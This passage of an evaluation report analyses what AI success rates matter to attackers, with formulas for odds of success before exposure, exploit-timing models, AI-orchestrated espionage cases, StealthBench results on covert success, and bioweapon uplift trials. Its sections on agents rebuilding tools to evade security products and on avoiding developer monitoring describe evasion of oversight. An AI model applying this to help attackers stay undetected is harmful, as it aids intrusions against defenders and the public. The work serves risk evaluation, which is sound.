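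The Binance theft distorts the apparent trend in average losses. Lee (2026), in *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say*, cites Chainalysis figures showing that the average loss per suspected North Korean attack rose from $50.65 million in 2021 to $185.65 million in 2026. If Chainalysis's total for 2026 is close to the $7.4 billion that TRM Labs gives, there were about 40 attacks, and those other than Binance averaged around $27 million, roughly half the 2021 average.

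The attackers don't keep everything they steal. TRM Labs reports that cryptocurrency issuers and the operators of one network froze nearly $2.7 billion after the Binance theft. According to the researcher Michael Barnhart, quoted in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026), TraderTraitor quickly passes stolen funds to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers then bear the risk of freezes. North Korea's gain may therefore be far below $6.36 billion, but some of it may have been safe within days.

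### The failures nobody recorded

The 100 North Korean thefts are all successes, and no public source gives the number of attempts. The success rate would be 1% if there were 10,000 attempts and 0.01% if there were a million, but the published losses would be the same in either case.

Small successes are missing too. The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* notes that mainstream counts leave out hundreds of smaller thefts from individuals, company founders and small projects. Leaving these out makes the average gain look too high, and leaving out failures makes attacks look too reliable, so both omissions exaggerate how well a typical attempt pays.

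Other gaps work in the opposite direction. The LockBit database is missing 35 victim records, nearly twice the number of known payers. Gray and colleagues think someone removed records deliberately, and Compass Security suggests that the gang may have deleted successful cases. Victims who pay without hiring Coveware or answering a survey are also hard to count. Correcting the published averages would require knowing how large each gap is.

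### Who can afford to keep failing

An evaluator who finds a low success rate needs to know whether the plausible payoffs would justify paying for a long run of failures, and which attackers could afford them. The evaluator should estimate the payoffs as a range that includes the largest plausible success, because an average of ordinary cases may leave out most of the money attackers could make.

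Suppose an attempt on a cryptocurrency exchange costs $100,000, including months of human work, and succeeds 0.1% of the time. The expected cost per success is $100 million. The attack loses money if a success yields $65 million, the average North Korean theft before Binance, but makes a profit if it yields $128 million, the average after Binance, at least before subtracting laundering fees and frozen funds. Because one event changes the result, an evaluator should publish both calculations.

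For a 90% chance of at least one success, the attacker would need about $230 million. Hardly any criminal gang could risk that much, but a state that stole about $2 billion in 2025 could. A state can also train its hackers. Lee reports that North Korea selects students talented in mathematics and science for three to five years of training in cyberwarfare. Such a programme can keep paying its hackers through years without a success, whereas a LockBit affiliate who earns nothing has to find another income.

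The jackpot attack from the start of this section costs much less per success, an expected $500,000, and suits a different group of attackers. A person with $10,000 has a 2% chance of at least one success. The LockBit administrator would have a 61% chance if they spent the $466,000 collected in about four months. By contrast, almost any criminal could find the $514 needed for a 90% chance on Irregular's cryptography challenge.

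An attacker's budget can also change suddenly. If someone with $5,000 happens to win the $1 million jackpot, the winnings will pay for 20,000 more attempts, which give an 86% chance of winning again. Evaluators who assign each kind of attacker a fixed budget should therefore allow for a few who start out poor and become able to pay for thousands of failed attempts.

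## Attackers for whom failure is costly

A state that can pay for thousands of attempts gains little from that money if its operation ends the first time defenders notice an attempt. Irregular recommends expected cost per success as a measure, but makes an exception for such operations. The success rate these operations need depends on how often a failed attempt exposes the attacker.

### The chance of succeeding before exposure

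Suppose a targeted attacker wants to get into one guarded network. Each attempt succeeds with probability p. Each failed attempt leads to exposure with probability d, and exposure ends the operation. An attempt fails without exposure with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), and the attacker can then try again with the same prospects as before. If E is the chance of eventually succeeding, then E = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)E, so:

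*E = p ÷ (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))*

If p is 1% and d is 5%, E is 0.01 ÷ 0.0595, or about 17%. Under the formula for k attempts, which ignores exposure, the chance would be close to 100% for someone who could keep trying.

The same result is easier to use as odds:

*E ÷ (1 − E) = p ÷ ((1 − p) × d)*

An operator who wants a 90% chance needs odds of 9 to 1. If d is 5%, the odds of success on a single attempt must be 9 × 0.05 = 0.45, or a success rate of about 31%. The table gives the success rate needed in other cases. In the last column, every failure leads to exposure, so the attacker has only one attempt.

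| Chance the attacker wants | d = 1% | d = 5% | d = 20% | d = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0% | 4.8% | 17% | 50% |
| 90% | 8.3% | 31% | 64% | 90% |
| 99% | 50% | 83% | 95% | 99% |

A larger budget soon stops helping. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p) and a 5% chance of exposure (d), the operation succeeds or is exposed after about 17 attempts on average, however much money is left.

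| Attempts the attacker can afford | Chance of success with no risk of exposure | Chance of success if d = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| 20 | 18% | 12% |
| 50 | 39% | 16.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 16.8% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 16.8% |

The attacker would do better to spend the money on improving each attempt. Doubling the success rate to 2% raises the chance of eventual success to 29%, and so does halving d. Buying separate ways into the network would also help. Three of them, each with a 17% chance of success, would give a 42% chance in total, but only if exposure on one didn't put the defenders on guard against the others.

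An attacker with many possible targets can tolerate the same odds. Someone who attacks 1,000 such networks, trying each until the attack succeeds or the defenders react, can expect about 168 successes. Being detected at one company usually doesn't prevent the attacker from breaching the others. The exception is an attack that relies on a single secret flaw, because detection can lead to a patch that fixes the flaw everywhere.

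The 17% is probably too high for a real target. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but failures often repeat for the same reason. It also keeps d constant, although a false alarm may make defenders more watchful.

### What exposure costs

The smallest loss from a failed attack is the method the attacker used to get in. An attacker who used a stolen password needs another one, while an attacker who used a flaw that nobody else knew about may lose every other target that runs the same software. Those targets won't all be lost at once, since some will be slow to patch the flaw. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) cites a study in which about 30% of disclosed flaws remained unpatched after a month.

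When an attack is exposed, the victim can also learn who was responsible. A government may then respond with sanctions or an attack of its own, and a criminal may go to prison. Axelrod and Iliev write that the discovery of widespread Chinese industrial espionage caused so much hostility in the United States that President Obama's national security adviser called cybersecurity a key to relations between the two countries.

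These losses can be added to the break-even calculation. Let G be the gain from a success and L the loss from exposure. Leaving aside the price of the runs, an attempt is worth making if p × G is greater than (1 − p) × d × L, or:

*p ÷ (1 − p) > d × L ÷ G*

Suppose d, the chance that a failed attempt exposes the attacker, is 5%. If the harm to the attacker from exposure would be ten times the gain from success, an attempt is worthwhile only if the success rate is above 33%. If the harm would be a tenth of the gain, a success rate of 0.5% is enough.

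### When to use a secret capability

Part of L is the value of what the attacker could have done later with the same capability. Axelrod and Iliev modeled the choice between using a capability now and saving it for later, using two main quantities. Stealth (S) is the probability that a capability will still work in the next period, for example a year later, if its owner uses it now. Persistence (P) is the same probability if the owner saves it.

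What is at stake varies from year to year, and the owner uses the capability only when the stakes reach a chosen threshold. Using it brings a gain now, plus the later value of the capability if it survives. Waiting brings only the later value. If h is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold, G is the average gain when they do, and w is the discount on gains a year away, the capability is worth:

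*V = h × G ÷ (1 − w × P + h × w × (P − S))*

In their main example, the stakes each year are the roll of a die and w is 0.9. With a Persistence of 0.8 and a Stealth of 0.4, the best policy is to act on a 3 or higher, and the capability is worth 5.8. If Stealth rises to 0.7, the owner should act on any roll, and the value rises to 9.5. If Stealth falls to 0.1, the value drops to 4.3. Higher Persistence favors waiting, because a capability that is likely to remain usable is worth saving. Rare, very high stakes also favor waiting. If the six results are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, an owner with the original Persistence and Stealth should wait for one of the top three.

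The model has no separate success rate, but one can be added by multiplying every gain by p, the probability of success. This lowers the capability's value in proportion but does not change the best threshold for using it, so unreliability alone is not a reason to wait. It becomes a reason if failures are more likely than successes to reveal the capability, because a low success rate then also means low Stealth.

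Governments that buy secret exploits may pay extra for ones that rarely fail, but there is little market evidence either way because most buyers and sellers keep their deals private. Axelrod and Iliev report that the most valuable exploits could sell for over $100,000, but a price alone doesn't show how much the buyer paid for reliability.

AI may be lowering Persistence, which would reduce what attackers lose when an attempt exposes a flaw. When Axelrod and Iliev wrote, other people had independently rediscovered only 3% to 5% of the flaws found in two major browsers over three years, so an attacker could keep a secret flaw for a long time. They predicted that more searching for flaws would lower Persistence, push down prices and lead attackers to use the flaws they had sooner. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that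 Google counted 22 previously unknown flaws in use by attackers in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. That fits the prediction, though better detection could also have raised the count. An attacker who expects to lose a flaw soon anyway has less reason to hold it back from an attempt with a 10% chance of success.

### Succeeding without being noticed

The formula for E assumes that successes stay hidden. But an attack can reach its goal and still expose the attacker, and most tests would record it as an ordinary success. *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) tries to separate hidden successes from exposed ones. Its 14 simulated tasks are based on 11 real incidents in which security-testing agents found a flaw but behaved in a way that a careful professional would avoid. Its main metric is the share of runs in which the model solves the task and a majority of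 three AI judges finds no such lapse.

Eight models solved the task in 68% of 771 usable runs, but only 44% of runs were clean solves, meaning solves without a lapse. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest clean-solve rate, at 53.8%. GLM 5.2 cost $0.31 per solve and $0.54 per clean solve, while GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.12 and $2.05. Any attacker could afford the difference, but an attacker whose lapse has alerted the defenders can't simply pay for another run.

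If c is the chance that an attempt succeeds cleanly and r is the chance that it exposes the attacker, whether or not it succeeds, the chance of a clean success before exposure is c ÷ (c + r). If every lapse in a solved run meant exposure and failed runs never did, Claude Opus 4.8 would achieve a clean success before exposure 66% of the time. The figure would be 85% for Trinity Large Thinking, which solved tasks only half as often, because few of its solves included a lapse. An operator with one quick attempt should prefer Opus, while one who can wait but must avoid exposure might prefer the weaker model.

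The comparison is rough because Trinity may have solved the tasks on which it was easiest to be careful. Results also varied widely between tasks. Four tasks were never solved cleanly by any model, and one was solved cleanly in every run. With only 14 tasks, a slightly different selection could have changed the averages a great deal.

The judging has weaknesses too. All three judges were among the eight models tested, although they didn't know which model had produced a run. They were unanimous in 88% of cases, but no human experts checked whether they were right. The instructions to the models never mentioned stealth, so an operator who asked for it might see fewer lapses. The simulations also had no defenders, so they don't show whether anyone would have detected what the judges considered a lapse.

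### A state campaign that mostly failed

At least one state has apparently used AI agents that failed against most of their targets, which suggests that states do not always need high success rates. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but gives no exact number. If a handful means three to six, between 10% and 20% of the targets were breached.

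This success rate is per target. The number of attempts on each target isn't public, so the rate per attempt could be much lower. Some attacks may have been stopped early because they looked unpromising. Human operators chose the targets and had to approve each move from reconnaissance to a break-in, so they could drop weak cases before the riskier step. The break-ins they approved may therefore have had a success rate higher than 10% to 20%.

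Failures wasted little of the group's own work. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

The group was exposed through its AI supplier, Anthropic, which noticed the sustained activity, banned accounts over the next ten days and notified affected organisations. Every attack depended on Anthropic's model, so a single detection put all of them at risk. For an attacker who uses a closed model, d has to include the chance that the developer notices, which grows with the number of targets. Attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines avoid this risk.

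### Cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes three more operations with enough detail for a rough comparison.

| Operation | Organisations targeted | Known successes |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored espionage, 2025 | About 30 | "A handful" |
| Espionage consistent with Russian state activity | More than 20 | Email taken from at least 8 |
| Espionage by a Chinese-speaking group | About 50 | 3 described |
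| Criminals seeking an unreleased Claude model | About 30 | None reached the model |

These are poor estimates of success rates. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, it sees only what attackers do with its own models, and some successes may be missing from its account. The cases do show that espionage groups will target dozens of organisations and fail against most of them.

The Russian-linked group had also found a way to limit the damage from exposure. Its AI agents checked whether security products could detect its tools and, if so, rebuilt them until the products no longer could. Detection used to force such a group to spend time developing replacements. If the tools are replaced automatically, the group may lose one computer or one victim after a failure instead of its whole set of tools.

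Speed can have a similar effect. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) describes a program that can turn any large language model into an automated attacker. According to the FBI, both criminals and states use it. Many of its attempts set off defenders' sensors, but it works too quickly for defenders to keep up easily, and some intrusions reach privileged access in under three hours. The d in the formula should therefore be the chance that defenders notice and respond in time. An attack that sets off every alarm can have a low d if nobody responds until the next morning, though the attacker may still face consequences afterwards.

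State-linked hackers may have accepted that trade-off even against intelligence agencies. Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026) summarises a New York Times report in which US officials said they were quite confident that China-affiliated hackers had broken into an unclassified system used by the CIA. The hackers also likely used Artex on an FBI crime database. The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* reports that Reuters couldn't verify the story. No count of failed attempts is public.

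Google's investigators saw the same preference for speed over stealth in what they believe was the first attack with no human involvement at any stage. Otto reports that the tools left conspicuous traces even when they succeeded. The hackers were Russian speakers who appeared to target French media, entertainment and education websites. Google didn't link them to a state.

One count suggests much higher success rates. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that four of Switzerland's first five confirmed attacks with AI agents succeeded. But five cases is a very small sample, and a government is more likely to hear about a break-in than about a failed attempt.

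### Tolerance belongs to the operation

Some state attackers must stay hidden, but many state operations don't require it. Axelrod and Iliev give examples of both. Stuxnet, the computer worm that disabled about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, had to stay hidden to keep working, and did so for 17 months. They describe everyday Chinese espionage as frequently discovered, but it continued because many targets had weak defences. When Iran attacked the oil company Saudi Aramco, the malware reached 30,000 workstations and the company noticed promptly. They suggest that Iran wanted to show audiences at home and abroad that it was not passive, in which case secrecy would have defeated the purpose.

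Criminals vary as much in what they risk by failing. The group that wanted an unreleased Claude model had a specific target, but it attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen routes, so a single failure evidently mattered little to it. Silent Ransom's members sometimes walked into law firms' offices, where they risked arrest on the spot.

The table applies the break-even condition to three operations that the same state might run, using a d of 5% and invented losses.

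| Operation | Loss from exposure, compared with the gain | Success rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting email from many organisations | One tenth | 0.5% |
| Using a secret flaw worth as much as the information sought | Equal | 4.8% |
| Sabotage that would bring retaliation | 20 times | 50% |

A model with a 5% success rate would be useful for the first operation, barely worth using for the second and far too unreliable for the third. An evaluator who assumes only that the attacker is a state therefore can't tell whether 5% is dangerous. The evaluator also has to make assumptions about what the state wants from the target, how likely a failure is to expose the state, and what it would lose if exposed.

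## Attackers who cannot tell whether an attempt worked

The formulas for repeated attempts assume that an attacker who plans to keep trying until one succeeds can recognise the success. That is reasonable for a criminal breaking into computers, but a group trying to make a weapon may have one usable result among many useless ones and no way to tell them apart.

### The price of checking

Suppose a model gives 100 answers to a problem and exactly one is right. An attacker who checks them one at a time will find the right one in about 50 seconds on average if each check takes a second, but in more than four years if each check takes a month. A laboratory that can run all 100 month-long checks at once needs only a month, which is why the researchers who tested nearly 300 phage genomes could work with a success rate of about 5%.

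Checks also cost money. If they are always correct, the expected cost of a success that the attacker can recognise is:

*(cost per run + cost per check) ÷ success rate*

If 1% of attempts succeed, each run costs $1 and each check costs $2,000, an attacker spends about $200,000 on average to find one success. Making the runs free would save $100, so cheaper AI models help this attacker very little unless they also make checking cheaper.

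Many checks are also unreliable. Let p be the share of answers that are right, t the share of right answers that the check accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The odds that an accepted answer is right are:

*p ÷ (1 − p) × t ÷ f*

The table assumes that the check accepts 90% of right answers.

| Wrong answers that the check accepts | Chance that an accepted answer is right, if 1% of all answers are | The same, if 10% of all answers are |
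|---|---|---|
| All (no check) | 1% | 10% |
| 50% | 1.8% | 17% |
| 10% | 8.3% | 50% |
| 1% | 48% | 91% |

For a group that can act only once, these percentages matter more than the model's success rate. Better checking can also make up for worse answers. A model that is right 1% of the time, with a check that accepts 1% of wrong answers, is about as useful as one that is right 10% of the time, with a check that accepts 10% of wrong answers. Most capability tests score only the answers. An AI model could also do the checking, but it will probably accept a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake that produced it.

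### Fast feedback in cyber tasks

Attackers on computer systems can usually check quickly and almost perfectly whether an attempt worked. Wei points out in *The “Bubble” of Risk* that the attacker either has breached the system or hasn't.

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, measured how much such feedback and a little computing can help an attacker. They gave an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, 36 hacking tasks from a contest for high-school students. With one run per task, it solved 58% on average. The model then retried the tasks it had failed, without help from a person or a stronger model. Before each new run, it read the record of its last failure and wrote itself advice on what to stop doing and what to try instead. The first round left an average of 16.2 tasks unsolved. After ten rounds only 6.7 remained,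 so the model had solved about 81%.

The paper's headline result is a gain of more than 40% for less than $36 of computing. That gain is relative to the 58% baseline, so the success rate rose by about 23 percentage points.

Most of the improvement came from trying again. After ten runs, the agent had left about 7.0 tasks unsolved without advice and 6.7 with it. Wei and colleagues consider the advice more dangerous than rerunning because it makes the search more efficient, but in these counts it was never ahead by as much as one task. The 81% is the share of tasks solved at least once in ten rounds, not the success rate of a single run.

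An attacker can use this method only on a target that can be reset or copied. For other targets, such as a login page that locks an account after several failures, Wei and colleagues assume the attacker has one try, so any improvement has to come from practice beforehand. Letting the model redesign its own procedure on practice tasks reduced failures from 16.2 to about 13, a much smaller gain.

The tasks were easy and the model is now old. On Cybench, a harder set of 40 challenges, the same agent failed about 37 in a single run. A current model would start from a much higher baseline, leaving less room for improvement on the contest tasks and more on difficult ones.

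### Aum Shinrikyo

Feedback in biology is usually much worse than in computer attacks. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, with mathematics, where checking a candidate solution takes almost no effort. In mathematics, methods that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have made progress on problems open for decades.

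The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known case of attackers who could not tell whether an attempt had worked. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls its biological weapons programme the most extensive discovered so far in any non-state group. According to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror*, the sect set up its first weapons laboratory in 1990 and sprayed large amounts of a toxin near US military bases, Japan's parliament and other sites. The toxin was harmless, and nobody noticed the attacks. In 1993 the sect released anthrax over a neighbourhood. Residents complained of a smell and some animals died, but no people were hurt.

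The sect had more success with chemical weapons. In March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway. Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, gives the toll as 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured.

Aum was able to make more than the one attempt often assumed for a group seeking mass casualties, because its biological releases failed so completely that they didn't expose it. Money doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle either, since the sect could pay for a laboratory, large quantities of material and about five years of weapons work. But it made only a handful of biological attacks in that time and learned little from them. When a release hurt nobody, its members could tell that it had failed, but not which of many steps had gone wrong.

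*Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) is a history of these programmes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its researchers interviewed former leading members, some of them on death row. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led the work, attributed part of the biological failure to a lack of practical skill. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him as saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". That skill includes noticing when something has gone wrong.

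It is hard to estimate a success rate from this, because several releases of the same harmless toxin are statistically closer to one failure than to several. The Nuclear Threat Initiative stresses how few cases there are to study, and Bleek counts only two known non-state efforts of this kind, the sect's and the anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001. He concludes that repeated failure did not discourage the sect. A low success rate may therefore deter such a group much less than it would deter a criminal who has to make a profit.

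### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, tested whether AI can supply the practical skill that novices lack. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The AI group could also search the internet, and its models ran without the usual safety filters. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which participants had access to AI. The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks, which used harmless materials to imitate the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

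Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

These success rates are per person over eight weeks, not per attempt, because participants could try each task as often as they liked. More than nine in ten did not finish, even though conditions were better than a secret group could count on. The researchers provided the equipment and materials, and on one task participants received laboratory results within a day.

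The secondary results were more favourable to AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

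The trial was too small for the success rates it found. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. At the actual rates, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also used old models, mostly from the generation of OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models.

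Novices failed partly because they couldn't judge the advice they received. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the chat records and laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks. The notebooks showed that only 29 people in the AI group had used a plan that could have worked, whereas the original analysis had counted 56 as choosing the right materials. Because only 12 went on to succeed, the original count had made practical skill look like the main obstacle. The models had often given wrong advice on a step that needed no laboratory work.

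Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% from the original count. Rodriguez and colleagues present the 41% as an upper estimate, since people who chose the wrong plan might have failed at the practical work anyway. They also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. A novice using such a model would more often start from a sound plan, even without being better at spotting a bad one.

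### Tests since the trial

Laboratory trials are slow. The trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to an account by one of its authors published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Companies launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. Much of the newer evidence therefore comes from tests on computers or on paper.

In one such study, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biology tasks as novices with only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, gives the underlying figures as about 5% without AI and 17% with it. Novices with AI still got roughly five in six answers wrong, so someone who can't tell which answers are right has gained much less than the fourfold improvement suggests.

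AI agents working without a novice do better. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that leading models match or exceed human experts on tasks that combine biology and software. In one laboratory demonstration, a model also wrote instructions that a robot used to assemble DNA. However, EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that AISI found models had improved on biology questions but still struggled to complete a DNA design task from start to finish.

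Developers' own reports can have the same gap. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan for making a dangerous virus, using either Beam or Kimi K3. Outside specialists helped write the marking scheme, but nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection acknowledges that the trial doesn't cover practical skill, troubleshooting, access to materials or whether the plans would work. The trial is relevant to a release decision because it can show whether Beam gives novices more planning help than a model they could already get, but it can't provide a success rate for the whole project. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

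### Why a rate of 5% divides people

Those who consider the risk small can point to several obstacles. Few novices finish even simplified tasks when given the materials, and a real group would also have to obtain those materials, set up a laboratory and join the steps together in secret. Each failed attempt can take weeks and teach the group very little. Aum Shinrikyo had a laboratory and years to work, but its biological weapons hurt nobody.

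Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), biosecurity researchers at the nonprofit SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that this overstates the difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks and learn to recognise common failures in weeks or months, but that diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. In their view, the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. If they are right, being unable to check results would delay a determined group by months, whereas on the more reassuring view it could stop the group altogether.

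AI might shorten this delay. METR notes that o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But experts wrote those questions and had already included the details that mattered. A novice has to notice the right details first, and 40% of the AI group in the trial never uploaded an image for a model to examine. The strongest reason for concern may therefore be people with some training, whom a trial limited to novices leaves out. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with university-level biology may benefit more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and judge the answers better.

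The number of groups also matters. If ten groups each had a 6% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 46%. The 6% is the trial's success rate, which is too high for a complete project, and the ten groups are hypothetical. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) discusses five cases in which Anthropic found scientists using Claude for worrying biological research, but such research doesn't necessarily mean that someone is planning an attack. Even if very few groups try and nearly all fail, one success could do enough harm to make a low success rate unacceptable.

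For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the trial's results before they were known. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. Virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the actual results, with medians of 30% and 40%. The survey also asked for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. After seeing the trial's results, the forecasters lowered their median from 0.3% to 0.2%.

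The respondents disagreed widely, which the medians do not show. In the first survey, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed considerably after respondents saw the trial results and each other's forecasts.

### Evidence that could settle more of it

Repeating the trial with current models would be the most direct test. Parry and colleagues found that forecasters expected about 7% of an AI group to finish in a 2026 repeat. If 25% finished, compared with 5% of the internet group, the median forecast for a major outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%, and if half finished, it would rise to 1.3%. So the forecasters expect a tenfold rise in laboratory success, from 5% to 50%, to raise the risk only about fourfold, presumably because a group would still face other obstacles. A repeat would need roughly 300 people in each group, about four times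 as many as the original, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Trials should also include people with some training, and teams. METR wants researchers to start piloting such designs now, because experts are harder to recruit than novices and success in original research is harder to define.

Researchers could also measure checking separately, by giving participants a mixture of sound and faulty results from harmless laboratory work and asking which ones they trust, with and without AI. The answers would provide the values of t and f in the formula for accepted answers. If novices with AI still accepted half of the faulty results, a low success rate would remain a serious obstacle for them. If they accepted only 1%, a group that acts only once could have a nearly even chance of having the right answer, even with a model that was right one time in a hundred.

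None of these trials can show how many groups are trying. That evidence has to come from police, intelligence services and the developers of closed models, who can see how people use their models.

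## Measuring success rates too low for an ordinary test

A wide-net attacker can profit from success rates so low that an ordinary test would record them as zero. In the smart-contract scan by Xiao and colleagues, the break-even rate was 0.066%. A model with that success rate would fail every run of a 20-run test about 99% of the time. An evaluator who sees only failures therefore has to work out how high the true success rate could be.

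### What a series of failures rules out

Evaluators usually treat a success rate p as ruled out when the chance that n independent runs would all fail, (1 − p)^n, is below 5%. The highest rate they can't rule out is the 95% upper limit, which is approximately:

*3 ÷ n*

This is the rule of three, where the 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. The rule is well established in medicine. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits the classic discussion to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who warned in 1983 against assuming there is no risk because no bad outcomes have occurred.

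| Runs, all failed | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Cost at $10 a run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | $100 |
| 20 | 14% | $200 |
| 100 | 3% | $1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | $10,000 |
| 4,300 | 0.07% | $43,000 |

AISI paid an average of roughly $10 per long cyber run. At that price, ruling out the success rate GPT-5 achieved on new smart contracts would cost $43,000 for one model and one kind of task.

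Ruling out a profitable attack also costs more when the payoff is larger, because a larger payoff lowers the break-even success rate. An evaluator who pays the same price per run as the attacker has to spend about three times the payoff from one success. That is about $5,500 for the average exploit in the smart-contract scan, $400,000 for the average LockBit ransom and $3 million for a $1 million payoff.

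In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies similar arithmetic to eight widely used sets of safety test questions. If a model gave a harmful answer 0.1% of the time, a test using the largest set, which has 2,100 questions, would still produce no harmful answers 12% of the time. A test using AdvBench, a popular set of 520 questions, would produce none 59% of the time. Kaur also argues that these tests are not worthless, since AdvBench would miss a true rate of 1% only 0.5% of the time.

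A task that a model has never solved may still have a success rate well above zero. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding model failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight of its runs. Slightly modified versions of the agent then ran each of those tasks eight more times and solved seven of them at least once. The study attributes these successes to chance rather than the modifications, since a task with a 10% success rate has a 43% chance of going unsolved in eight runs.

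### The range around one or two successes

When some runs succeed, the evaluator can calculate a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate. The lower end is the rate at which the test would have a 2.5% chance of producing at least that many successes, and the upper end is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of producing that many or fewer. Kimi K3's 1 success in 10 runs on The Last Ones gives an interval from 0.25% to 45%, so its true success rate could be far from 10%.

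The smart-contract scan made a small profit, but the interval for its success rate, about 0.01% to 0.25%, includes rates at which it would lose money. If the average gain stayed at $1,847, a scan of this size would lose about $3,000 at the lower end and make about $9,900 at the upper end. Distinguishing the measured rate of 0.070% from the break-even rate of 0.066% would require scanning roughly 1.6 million contracts at a cost of roughly $1.9 million, but only 2,849 contracts from a six-month period passed the study's filters.

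### Estimating a success that almost never happens

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways to estimate low success rates without doing thousands of full runs. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) describes both and tests their accuracy.

The milestone method splits a task into stages that the model must complete in order. The evaluator runs the model from the beginning many times and records how often it reaches the first milestone. The evaluator then starts new runs from that milestone, using either a solution written by a person or a saved run in which the model got that far. The evaluator repeats this for each stage and multiplies the success rates.

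Suppose a task has four stages and the model completes each one 10% of the time. Its success rate on the whole task is 0.01%, so 400 full runs would probably all fail. If the evaluator instead tests each stage separately 100 times, the model will succeed about ten times per stage. Multiplying the four measured rates gives a rough estimate of the overall rate, with a standard error of about 60% of the true value. Getting the same precision from full runs would take about 28,000 runs.

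The other method, expert best-of-N, is for tasks that the model can't complete even in stages. At each step, the model produces several possible outputs, and the evaluator ranks them by how likely the model was to produce them. A human expert picks the first one that seems to make progress, and the model continues from there. Choosing the output in position i multiplies the estimated success rate by:

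*1 ÷ (i × (i + 1))*

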